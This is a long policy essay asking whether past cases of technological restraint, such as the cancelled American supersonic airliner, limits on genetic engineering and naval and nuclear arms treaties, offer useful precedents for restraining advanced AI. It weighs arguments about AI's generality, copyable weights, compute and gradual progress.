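# Do Historical Precedents for Technological Restraint Apply to AI?

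## What are the precedents, and why might AI not fit them?

Technological restraint is the decision to hold back from building, finishing, using or spreading a technology that someone has reason to want. Governments, companies and scientific communities have practised it because of fear of accidents, moral objections, treaty commitments or doubts about the cost. This history matters to the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) because some people want to slow or stop the development of the most capable systems, and others reply that nobody can. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg discusses a general form of that reply, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability technology can provide unless research effectively ceases.

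People who think restraint is possible cite precedents, past cases in which people abandoned, delayed, capped or stopped the spread of a technology that they had reason to pursue. Critics accept many of these cases but deny that they apply to AI. They say the old cases concerned discrete artifacts with a recognisable design and purpose, such as one airliner or one type of reactor. AI, by contrast, has uses across the whole economy, improves gradually and exists as software that anyone holding it can copy. Whether anyone should restrain AI is a separate question.

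### Two lists of restrained technologies

Matthijs Maas, who worked on AI governance at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argued for taking the precedents seriously in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog. Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it, but the essay also covers delays that nobody decided on. Weavers worked without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because no one had thought of it. English investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Among the deliberate cases, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and a Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network.

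The essay draws on a longer survey, which Maas compiled to counter the pessimistic assumption that states and firms always race for a technology with strategic value. A secondary aim was to find points where law might intervene. In online comments about the project, Maas said that the survey had about 160 candidate cases, that many needed much further analysis, and that the scores for strength of restraint and relevance to advanced AI were subjective.

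The research group AI Impacts set a stricter test. A "resisted technological temptation", as defined in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, is a situation in which an actor might have expected to gain substantially from a technology and passed it up because of harms that would have fallen on others. The motive is part of the definition, so a project that died because it was too expensive does not qualify. The group wanted to know when ethical concern, or concern for distant people, can outweigh a large concrete incentive, since that is the situation an AI company would face. Its list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has only three investigated cases:

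| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (for example, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
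| Vaccine challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers) | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for Covid-19 | Ethics boards take blame for harm and get little credit for benefit |

Below these, AI Impacts lists about a dozen "plausible cases" that it has not investigated, including airships, human genetic engineering and fracking. It separately lists technologies that people did not pursue for reasons other than concern for others. That group includes Project Excalibur, an American plan for space-based missile defence, which AI Impacts has not investigated either. Maas includes Excalibur among projects that the United States gave up over risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts and Maas therefore disagree about why the project ended, which is the important part for an argument about AI.

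### Four kinds of restraint

Both lists mix outcomes that would require quite different things of a government. Some technologies were never built, such as the 10-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have had about 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Other projects, such as the American supersonic airliner, ended after funding had begun. A third group entered service with limits on their use. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, carried passengers for decades but was not allowed to fly at full speed over American land. Finally, some technologies exist but have spread to only a few of those who could use them. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, since states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 weapons programmes they started or considered.

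A decision never to build AI can now apply only to systems more capable than today's. Cancelling midway would mean ending a development project that a company or state has already paid for. A cap would limit how large or capable a system may be, or what its owner may do with it. Stopping the spread would mean denying other countries or groups the chips or the finished software. A precedent for one of these kinds of restraint is weak evidence for another. For example, Teller's bomb had no customers, whereas a cap on AI could affect people who already use it.

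### One aircraft, from funding to ban to repeal

The supersonic airliner is a useful case because it passed through two of the four kinds and is well documented. By 1960 many people assumed that airliners would keep getting faster. No private manufacturer could risk the cost of building a supersonic one, so governments paid. Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together. President Kennedy committed the United States to building a rival in June 1963, and by 1966 Washington had spent about $400 million, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde*.

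On the last day of 1966, the government chose Boeing's design, whose wings would swing to suit different speeds, over a simpler Lockheed proposal. Twenty-two months later, Boeing gave up on the swinging wing because it could not make the aircraft light enough to carry a profitable load. The American airliner could no longer enter service before 1978, while Concorde was still scheduled for 1972. Meanwhile, the environmental movement had made the American aircraft one of its main targets. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom like thunder, strong enough at close range to break windows.

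Congress ended the programme by cutting its funding. On March 18, 1971, the House voted 215–204 to remove all funds, and six days later the Senate voted 51–46 against restoring them. The League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* records that the amendment covered only the $134 million to continue two prototypes. The Nixon administration tried to revive the project in May, but the Senate rejected the attempt 58–37, according to a Reuters report in The Press (1971), and then voted 92–3 to approve termination payments to the firms involved.

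The airliner was an easy target for legislators because it was a single named project with one main contractor and one funder, and they could stop it by voting against one line of the budget. Sandberg, who compared past attempts to control technologies, finds that bans tend to work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the product, and when one body decides and enforces. The airliner fully met the first and last conditions. Timing also helped its opponents. American Heritage's history suggests that supporters might have prevailed with their arguments about the balance of payments, technological leadership and research benefits if the project had been further along, with more money spent and more jobs at stake.

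The vote did not stop Concorde from flying. But the United States could control its own airspace, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the country. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency was concerned about the sonic boom rather than the speed itself. Researchers at the time could not say how much boom was acceptable, so the agency banned the speed, which was easy to measure. A 1978 rule extended the protection to booms from aircraft flying offshore on their way to or from American airports. Pan Am and TWA had dropped their options on Concorde in 1973 because they doubted they could sell enough tickets on a 100-seat aircraft that burned more fuel than a Boeing 747. Only the state-owned airlines of Britain and France bought it.

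The American rule covered only civil aircraft. Fighters were already flying faster than sound before the airliner project began, and test flights were allowed with special permission. The government has also moved to end the restraint. In June 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the FAA to repeal the overland ban, and the White House, in an accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2025), blamed decades of "stifling regulations" for holding back progress. In 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the speed limit with a limit on the sonic boom, which could exert no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot of pressure at the surface. The ban still applied in late August 2026, when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the new rule as pending. Public comments had closed on August 17.

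One country held back a single use of a technology over its own territory for more than fifty years. Anyone hoping to slow AI would consider that a long time. The delay is also compatible with the completion conjecture, which includes no date by which a technology must be developed.

### Did restraint stop them, or did they just not work?

A sceptic can fairly say that the 1971 votes against the supersonic airliner took little restraint. Environmental groups got much of the credit, but according to HistoryNet, the Senate debate was mostly about whether the airliner made economic sense, and most senators concluded that it did not. Concorde's losses suggest that they were right. Decades later Boeing dropped another supersonic project, saying that ordinary people could not have afforded the fares.

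Similar doubts apply to many of the listed cases. Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car to the petrol car's more masculine image, but the batteries of the time stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which might be enough to explain it. Maas also credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, while Sandberg notes that the technique was limited and unreliable and that militarily useful weather control still does not exist. Small-scale cloud seeding against drought continued, and Zahar Koretsky, whose research features in Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology*, found that the withdrawal of American federal money had little effect on it. AI Impacts chose its cases for the size of the potential gains, but it is unclear who could have captured those gains, which Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our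 technological temptations project*, calls the biggest reason for doubt. For example, a vaccine two months earlier would have been worth a fortune to the world, but perhaps not much to Pfizer. Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make AI harder to resist.

Maas argues that the bias runs the other way, making restraint look rarer than it was. People remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, but a weapon that nobody built leaves little or no record. In Maas's account, historians who do find such a case know that the project ended, so they wrongly conclude that it could never have worked and that everyone involved knew it. The American supersonic airliner gives this argument some support, because the people deciding its future in 1971 did not have Concorde's financial results, and supporters could point to orders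 from 26 airlines for 122 of the aircraft.

A technology can fail commercially because people restrained it, which the split between "restrained" and "uneconomic" hides. An airliner barred from flying fast over land loses routes and the revenue from them. Korzekwa finds the same pattern in nuclear power, where the cost of each new plant fell with experience until about 1970. Opposition and regulation then reduced the number of plants built, so builders learned less and costs rose.

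I find no way to settle the balance of these biases from the lists.

Neither list counts the attempts that failed, and Sandberg's chapter describes many, including Canada's long prohibition of margarine, the campaigns against file sharing, and the worldwide effort against recreational drugs. Without a count of failures, we can't calculate a success rate to apply to AI, whether the true number of successes is 160 or a thousand. The lists are still enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens, since that takes only a handful of well-documented cases. Maas concludes only that genuine concern about risk, treaties, standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive "in a few cases".

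### What a government would be restraining

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large mathematical functions. Text goes in as numbers, and a prediction of the next fragment of text comes out. A model's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them.

Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. A computer shows the model a passage, compares its prediction with the fragment that really came next, and nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on tasks and graded answers, so that it follows instructions and solves problems. The whole computation is a training run, and its size is the number of single arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes. A common rule of thumb for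 the first stage is six operations per weight per fragment. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is work for thousands of specialised chips running together in a data center for weeks. Compute is the general word for this computing power.

The end result is a file of 100 billion weights, which at two bytes each takes up about 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Some developers keep the file secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

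Running the finished model is called inference. It takes roughly two operations per weight for each fragment of text, so an answer of a thousand fragments takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, one thirty-billionth of the training run. Serving millions of users still fills data centers, but one copy needs only a few chips. The Concorde is a poor precedent here because each additional plane needed its own airframe and engines, whereas another copy of a model needs just a copy of the file and hardware to run it on.

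### The objection

Maas conceded part of the critics' case from the start. Past restraint was easier when a technology's development was long and uncertain with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when one institution owned the work, or when the public disliked the technology. Maas judged these features absent or weaker in AI. Public opinion may have shifted, since Korzekwa thought by April 2023 that the public seemed ready to support concrete limits. Maas seems right about the other two features, both of which the American airliner had.

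Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the fullest case against the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They first argue that AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Splitting the atom has civilian uses, but its most important political application is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across most of the economy, and its most common applications will probably be commercial.

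Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI lacks an excludable input, meaning an ingredient that those who have it can deny to others. A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, both of which are scarce. The closest equivalent in AI is compute, and they acknowledge that few companies supply it. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and Nvidia dominates chip design. But smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China, rivals have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Trained models are also software, and companies profit from distributing them widely.

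The third difference is that AI's strategic value rises with its performance, as with aircraft carriers or combustion engines, so there is no single moment of acquisition to prevent. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one transforms its strategic position. Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception for AI, since a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead.

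They reject an "IAEA for AI", a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but not restraint in general. They prefer standards like those that govern drugs and civil aviation. Of the four kinds of restraint, the lack of an input like uranium mainly makes it harder to stop the spread of AI. A company or government can cancel its own project without denying anyone such an input. AI's generality affects more kinds of restraint, because almost any limit, including one that a country imposes on itself, means giving up more uses.

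*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many uses of the comparison do not depend on a close similarity between AI and nuclear technology. One use is to borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. For example, one proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. Another is to draw warnings from cases such as the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once took equally ambitious ones seriously.

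This is a good defence of studying the nuclear case, and a limited one. Hatz selected works that engage with nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, so most of the authors had already decided that the comparison was worth making. And Hatz counts the discovery that a nuclear policy would *fail* for AI as a valuable lesson. An analogy can succeed on that standard while restraint remains impossible. Feasibility depends on the particular differences, and five of them need testing:

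- Generality: does a technology with uses everywhere cost too much to restrain?
- Gradual progress: if AI improves by degrees, is there any point at which a government could draw a line and defend it?
- Dual use: when the same system serves civilian and military ends, can one state check that another is keeping to a limit?
- Copying: once the weights exist as a file, can anyone halt or recall them?
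- Compute: does the concentrated supply of advanced chips give governments a hold comparable to the one that uranium and plutonium provide, and for how long?

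## Does AI's generality make restraint too costly?

Economists call a technology general-purpose when people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) looked for each of these traits in generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. In a shorter paper, *Generative AI* (2026), they contrast the electric dynamo with the lightbulb. The lightbulb raised productivity until the market was full, and then the effect faded. The dynamo raised it for much longer because people kept inventing new things to run on electricity.

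AI is already widely used, though estimates differ enormously. The US Census Bureau found that about 17 percent of American firms used AI in March 2026, whereas the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 percent in November 2025. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap to sampling, since the Census Bureau surveys mostly small firms and McKinsey draws heavily on large corporations. According to Gallup, half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it every day.

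Improvement is easier to see. Through 2024, better methods halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. A $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. The further inventions include programs that write and test software, handle medical paperwork or help robots navigate. Baily and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive". The OECD's *Is generative AI a general purpose technology?* reached a similar view in 2025 and warned that productivity gains may come late. On this evidence, AI is a general-purpose technology that most American firms have yet to adopt.

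### Why many uses should mean a high price

The argument against restraint begins with forgone benefits. Without the American supersonic airliner, some travellers spent a few more hours in the air, but halting AI would mean losing benefits in every industry that uses it or soon might. *Stop the AI Pause*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, gives energy as an example. AI already makes existing nuclear reactors more efficient, and the institute expects it to be essential for running fusion reactors safely. A paper from the Hoover Institution counts the "beneficial applications problem" among the hard limits on regulating AI's development.

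People who benefit from a technology also tend to defend it. The industries that gain from AI, the firms that sell it and the armed forces that want it all have a reason to resist limits. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) cites the French company Mistral, which lobbied European regulators to relax their rules on general-purpose AI. Mistral argued that strict rules would stop European firms from catching up with their rivals.

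The argument's last point is that AI has no single substitute. When governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, refrigerator makers could switch to other coolants. But a programmer, a hospital and an air force would each need a different replacement for AI.

For many of today's civilian uses of AI, the substitute is the person or older software that did the work before, usually at a higher cost. An army can less easily accept a method that is slower or more expensive than its enemy's, so the lack of a substitute hinders restraint most in military competition.

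### Have major powers given up weapons they could not replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear precedent for major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. They class nuclear weapons as deep but narrow, because they transformed war and changed little else, and early information technology as broad but shallow. They expect advanced AI to be both broad and deep.

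They address several apparent counterexamples. States could ban biological weapons partly because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, but few people then thought weapons in space would be militarily effective, and the treaty restricted deployment rather than development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not yet work well enough to change the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once the technology began to look viable.

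Major powers have accepted inspection, so Emery-Xu and colleagues go too far when they list the arms control treaties signed since 1868 and conclude that none is a precedent for verified limits on those powers. Their list includes the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which they describe as having an "intrusive verification regime", and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites. However, both treaties fit the narrower claim about substitutes. The 1987 treaty eliminated ground-launched missiles of certain ranges, but each side kept missiles on ships and aircraft. States that gave up poison gas still had explosives, and the strongest of them had nuclear weapons.

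The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) are a harder case, because they limited the number of deployed nuclear warheads, for which there was no substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns, since another warhead was worth relatively little once Washington and Moscow could each be sure of striking back after a surprise attack. Strictly, START does not contradict their claim, because it capped existing weapons and did not restrict development. But the treaties show that a state can limit something irreplaceable if the next unit adds little to its security.

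The claim is also rather hard to disprove, because a state with nuclear weapons has a substitute of sorts for almost any other weapon. The claim is better evidence of what states have bargained away so far than of what they would refuse to give up.

Both points bear on AI. A country that agreed not to build a stronger model would still have its existing ones, and these might be an adequate substitute as long as its rivals kept to the same limit. No one knows whether the next model is like the next warhead. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the incentive to take risks for a more powerful system might fall as AI improves, or might never fall.

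### Two attempts to restrain part of genetic engineering

People who want limits on AI can reply that restraint can cover only part of a technology, either one use or everything above a certain level of ability. Genetic engineering is a good test of this reply because, like AI, it has uses in medicine, farming and industry. Scientists and governments have restrained two parts of it, with very different results.

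The first attempt concerned recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that the biologist Robert Pollack feared the altered bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. Mertz gave up the experiment. In July 1974 her supervisor, Paul Berg, and other scientists published a letter calling for a voluntary halt to experiments that would give bacteria resistance genes of a type their species did not already carry, and to experiments that would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply.

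The signatories also asked for a meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The biologist David Baltimore opened it by ruling out discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. Participants spent most of the three and a half days on the technical risks. They agreed on safety measures that allowed research to go ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the scientists themselves were the most determined to end the moratorium.

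The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines in 1976 requiring the institutions it funded to set up safety committees, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The NIH soon loosened the rules as it learned more about the risks. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* reports that it had exempted some kinds of experiments from review by the early 1980s.

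There was also money to be made from the research. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had both signed the letter, and four months after it, in November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on their behalf. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976 and joined a race to produce human insulin in bacteria. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules during their own insulin work. Yi finds little evidence that anyone was effectively regulating the technology during these races.

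The second attempt concerned germline changes, which alter eggs, sperm or embryos and pass to later generations. Gene therapy on somatic cells, such as those in bone marrow, affects only the patient. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) traces American policy to a short paragraph that three members of an NIH working group drafted during a lunch break on April 1, 1985. It said that the NIH's advisory committee would consider proposals for somatic therapy but would not "at present" consider germline proposals. The paragraph stood with minor changes until 2019, when the NIH disbanded the committee.

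That policy formally bound only researchers with NIH funding. But since 2016, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from acknowledging an application to produce heritable changes in humans, which amounts to a national ban. Dozens of other countries also prohibit heritable genome editing.

The most famous breach came from China in November 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the births as a failure of the Asilomar model, in which scientists govern themselves. The births show that a widespread prohibition can't stop every determined individual. But the prohibition in the United States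 outlasted the breach, and He Jiankui's prosecution made it riskier for others to do the same.

### Was heritable editing easy to give up?

The restraint on heritable editing has lasted for decades, and for most of that time patients lost little by it. Prospective parents who carry a genetic disease can often have embryos tested and choose one without it. Somatic therapy, which the committee allowed, can treat people who are already ill. By contrast, the early limits on recombinant DNA hindered a new source of insulin and a new industry, and they weakened within a few years. The two cases suggest that restraint lasts when the restricted part of a technology is worth little to those who give it up.

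These outcomes have other possible explanations besides usefulness. The NIH relaxed the recombinant DNA rules partly because the work turned out to be generally safe. If laboratory bacteria had caused an epidemic, the rules might have become stricter however valuable the industry was. Heritable editing met moral objections that did not depend on its usefulness. In June 1983, 51 religious leaders and theologians signed a letter against it that the activist Jeremy Rifkin had organised. Heritable editing offered small benefits and faced strong objections, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

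People with an interest in gene therapy also supported the 1985 decision. Walters and colleagues say that the working group wanted to create a safe haven for somatic research at a time of public alarm about human genetic engineering. Giving up the contentious work protected that research. Something similar could happen in AI if firms that profit from existing models came to accept a cap in exchange for being left alone. But the leading developers sell existing models while building the next ones, so they would lose more from a cap than the gene therapists lost in 1985.

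The restriction on editing human embryos has not stayed entirely within its intended scope, and some patients have lost a treatment as a result. Congress aimed its 2016 measure at embryo editing, but the wording also outlawed mitochondrial replacement, which lets a woman at risk of passing on a mitochondrial disease have a child with healthy mitochondria from a donor.

### What a ban on stronger AI would give up

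The best-known proposal to restrain only part of AI concerns superintelligence, meaning systems that would far surpass people at almost all mental work. Late in 2025 a coalition called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt urged Britain to take up the cause. The signatories listed by Hardin (2026) include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon. The range of signatories suggests that a technology that affects everyone can create a broad coalition for restraint as well as against it.

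Such a ban would leave the benefits of existing models largely intact. Companies could keep running them, building products around them and selling them to the many firms that do not yet use AI. The reactors in R Street's example would keep their efficiency gains, but any fusion plant that needed a stronger model would be delayed.

The strongest support for the idea that a cap on AI capabilities would sacrifice little economic value, at least at first, comes from two opponents of drastic intervention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They distinguish between developing AI methods, building applications with them, and adopting those applications, each of which moves at its own speed. They expect the economic transformation to take decades because businesses are slow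 to adopt new technology and reorganise around it. If they are right, much of the value available over the next several years will come from using existing capabilities, which a cap would still permit.

Under a long ban, however, the forgone benefit would probably grow every year. Continuing improvement is one of the three marks of a general-purpose technology, and according to Baily and colleagues it keeps renewing the cycle of adoption and invention. Without it, AI would gradually come to resemble the lightbulb, with gains that fade once everybody has it. Some improvement would continue under a cap on ability, because developers could still find new applications and make existing models cheaper to run, as Nvidia did in 2024 with chips that roughly quadrupled the output of language models for similar power.

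The loss could be largest in research. Baily and colleagues think that generative AI may also be an "invention in the method of invention", a tool that makes research more productive. Earlier tools of this kind helped people observe, analyse or communicate better. If stronger models would speed up the search for medicines or sources of energy, capping them would delay discoveries in many fields at once.

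Some supporters of delaying superintelligence expect plenty of growth anyway. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence until 2040, yet there is still "economic growth roughly doubling every year". The scenario isn't evidence that the benefits would survive a delay, but it does distinguish a pause of some years from a permanent ban, which would give up everything that superintelligence might have offered.

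The comparison with heritable editing begins to fail here. The ban on editing embryos removed one medical use of gene editing and left the others alone, whereas a ban on stronger AI would limit ability in every use, because a more capable model is likely to be better at programming, medicine and military planning. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) identifies generative AI's generality and adaptability as reasons it is a poor target for regulation.

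In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, so harmless users lost access too. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. The order shows that a government can block access to the most capable models for a few weeks, but it gives little evidence of how long users and developers would tolerate losing them.

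### Normal technology or separable danger?

The case for accepting this loss depends on whether the strongest systems pose a danger that weaker ones do not. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow economic change. But he disagrees with them about risk, because AI models can develop dangerous abilities that their makers did not foresee. He thinks this could justify the government stopping companies from selling some products.

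Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They point out that limits on what companies can release also affect people who have done no harm, and deny the public useful tools to stop a few criminals. They also doubt that the restriction would stay narrow. A government that began by restricting the most capable models might go on to require approval for every release, ban open-weight models or restrict where researchers can work. The unintended ban on mitochondrial replacement makes this worry more credible, though it came from one broadly worded clause rather than a series of new demands.

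Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks. When programs called worms began spreading across the internet and causing billions of dollars in damage, software makers improved browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them. Governments did not take people's computers away. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful and that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. Resilience suits attacks that leave time to recover, but it offers less protection if people lose control of AI altogether, which is what supporters of a superintelligence ban fear. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as an incoherent idea.

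Critics answer that we cannot infer how stronger systems will behave from AI's slow effects so far. *AI is not normal technology* makes this objection but still opposes slowing down, arguing that the West's adversaries would carry on. Someone can therefore believe AI is exceptional and conclude that restraint is even less practical.

The two camps are closer on existing AI than these exchanges suggest. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out what its co-authors agree on, though some of them expect superintelligence soon. They agree that AI will mostly behave like a normal tool until strong artificial general intelligence arrives, meaning AI that can match people across the range of mental work. They mainly disagree about what comes next, which is also what a ban would cover. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that superintelligence makes no sense,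 little would be lost by banning it, provided that the legal definition did not also cover useful models.

Whether states would accept the ban depends on what they expect to lose. Few governments ever expected heritable editing to make them rich or win them a war, but many expect both from stronger AI. They would therefore have reason to fear a rival's cheating more than China feared one rogue scientist. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single violation of an AI agreement might make the violator too powerful to punish.

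## Does gradual progress leave a line to draw?

When Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner, anyone could tell that no such aircraft was in service. Gradual progress makes a limit on AI harder to see. Developers release a slightly better model every few months, and a regulator who forbids one has to explain why the previous one was acceptable. Opponents can object to any limit on the grounds that a model just below it is nearly as capable.

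Horowitz and Kahn rely on this gradualness when they say that AI has no single moment of acquisition to prevent. But people often confuse the claim that the value of AI rises continuously, so each improvement is worth a little more than the last, with the claim that nobody can define and enforce a limit. The first can be true even if the second is false. For example, drivers get home slightly sooner with every extra mile per hour, but countries still set speed limits.

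Police enforce speed limits, but no police force enforces agreements between rival states. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to expect such agreements to be fragile when they limit quantities. "No gas" is a simple rule that two armies can follow without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. States have tried several limits on quantities, and these have held up better than his argument suggests.

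### Battleships by the ton

Battleships also improved by degrees. HMS *Dreadnought* displaced about 18,000 tons in 1906, and by 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan had all ordered or designed ships of more than 40,000 tons. Nothing in naval engineering separated a reasonable battleship from an excessive one. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the three countries, along with France and Italy, agreed to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 16 inches in calibre. Britain and the United States could each have a total of 525,000 tons of battleships in the long run, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The signatories scrapped dozens of old and half-built ships and agreed to start almost no new ones for ten years.

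The negotiators first had to agree on how to weigh a ship. The treaty defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel, so that navies with oceans to cross were not penalized for carrying more of it. The numbers were conventional, but the negotiators had reasons for them. The newest American and Japanese battleships already carried 16-inch guns and displaced slightly less than 35,000 tons, so the limit stopped growth without banning the ships each navy valued most.

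The limits on individual battleships mostly held until the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Before then, no signatory put a gun above the size limit on a new battleship. Italy broke the tonnage limit in 1934 by starting two battleships of more than 40,000 tons, which it declared as 35,000. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons.

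Meanwhile, the competition moved to smaller ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not cap the total, and the five navies built dozens of cruisers at or near the maximum size. Negotiators in Geneva failed to agree on a cap in 1927. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on one in London in 1930, eight years after the original treaty.

Designers also worked around the definitions. An aircraft carrier counted towards a country's allowance only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to displace about 8,000. The London treaty closed that gap. Japan then built its *Mogami*-class cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, which put them in a category where it still had tonnage to spare. It replaced the guns with 8-inch ones in 1939, after the treaties had lapsed. Each navy declared its own tonnages, and some lied. When the Italian cruiser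 *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British discovered that it was well over the limit.

The Washington treaty therefore succeeded for about a decade and a half in limiting what it measured, but it did much less to limit naval competition as a whole.

### Kilotons and percentages

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A 160-kiloton test is hardly more dangerous than a 140-kiloton one. Both countries said they would observe the limit from 1976, although the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. They could only estimate each other's yields imprecisely from seismic waves, so they agreed not to count one or two slight, accidental breaches a year as violations. American officials still accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because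 they misjudged how well the rock under the Soviet test site carried the waves. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site to improve its estimates.

The cap applied only to tests, so designers could still develop a larger warhead by testing it at reduced yield and calculating how it would perform at full yield. AI developers already do something similar when they train small models to predict how a large one will perform.

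Uranium enrichment has a similar conventional line. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, power reactors typically use 3 to 5 percent, and bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. The amount of material needed for a bomb falls steadily as enrichment rises, with no jump at 20 percent. But the International Atomic Energy Agency classes uranium as highly enriched from 20 percent upwards, and governments have organised safeguards and fuel exports around that figure for decades. Manufacturers often enrich research-reactor fuel to 19.75 percent to stay below the threshold.

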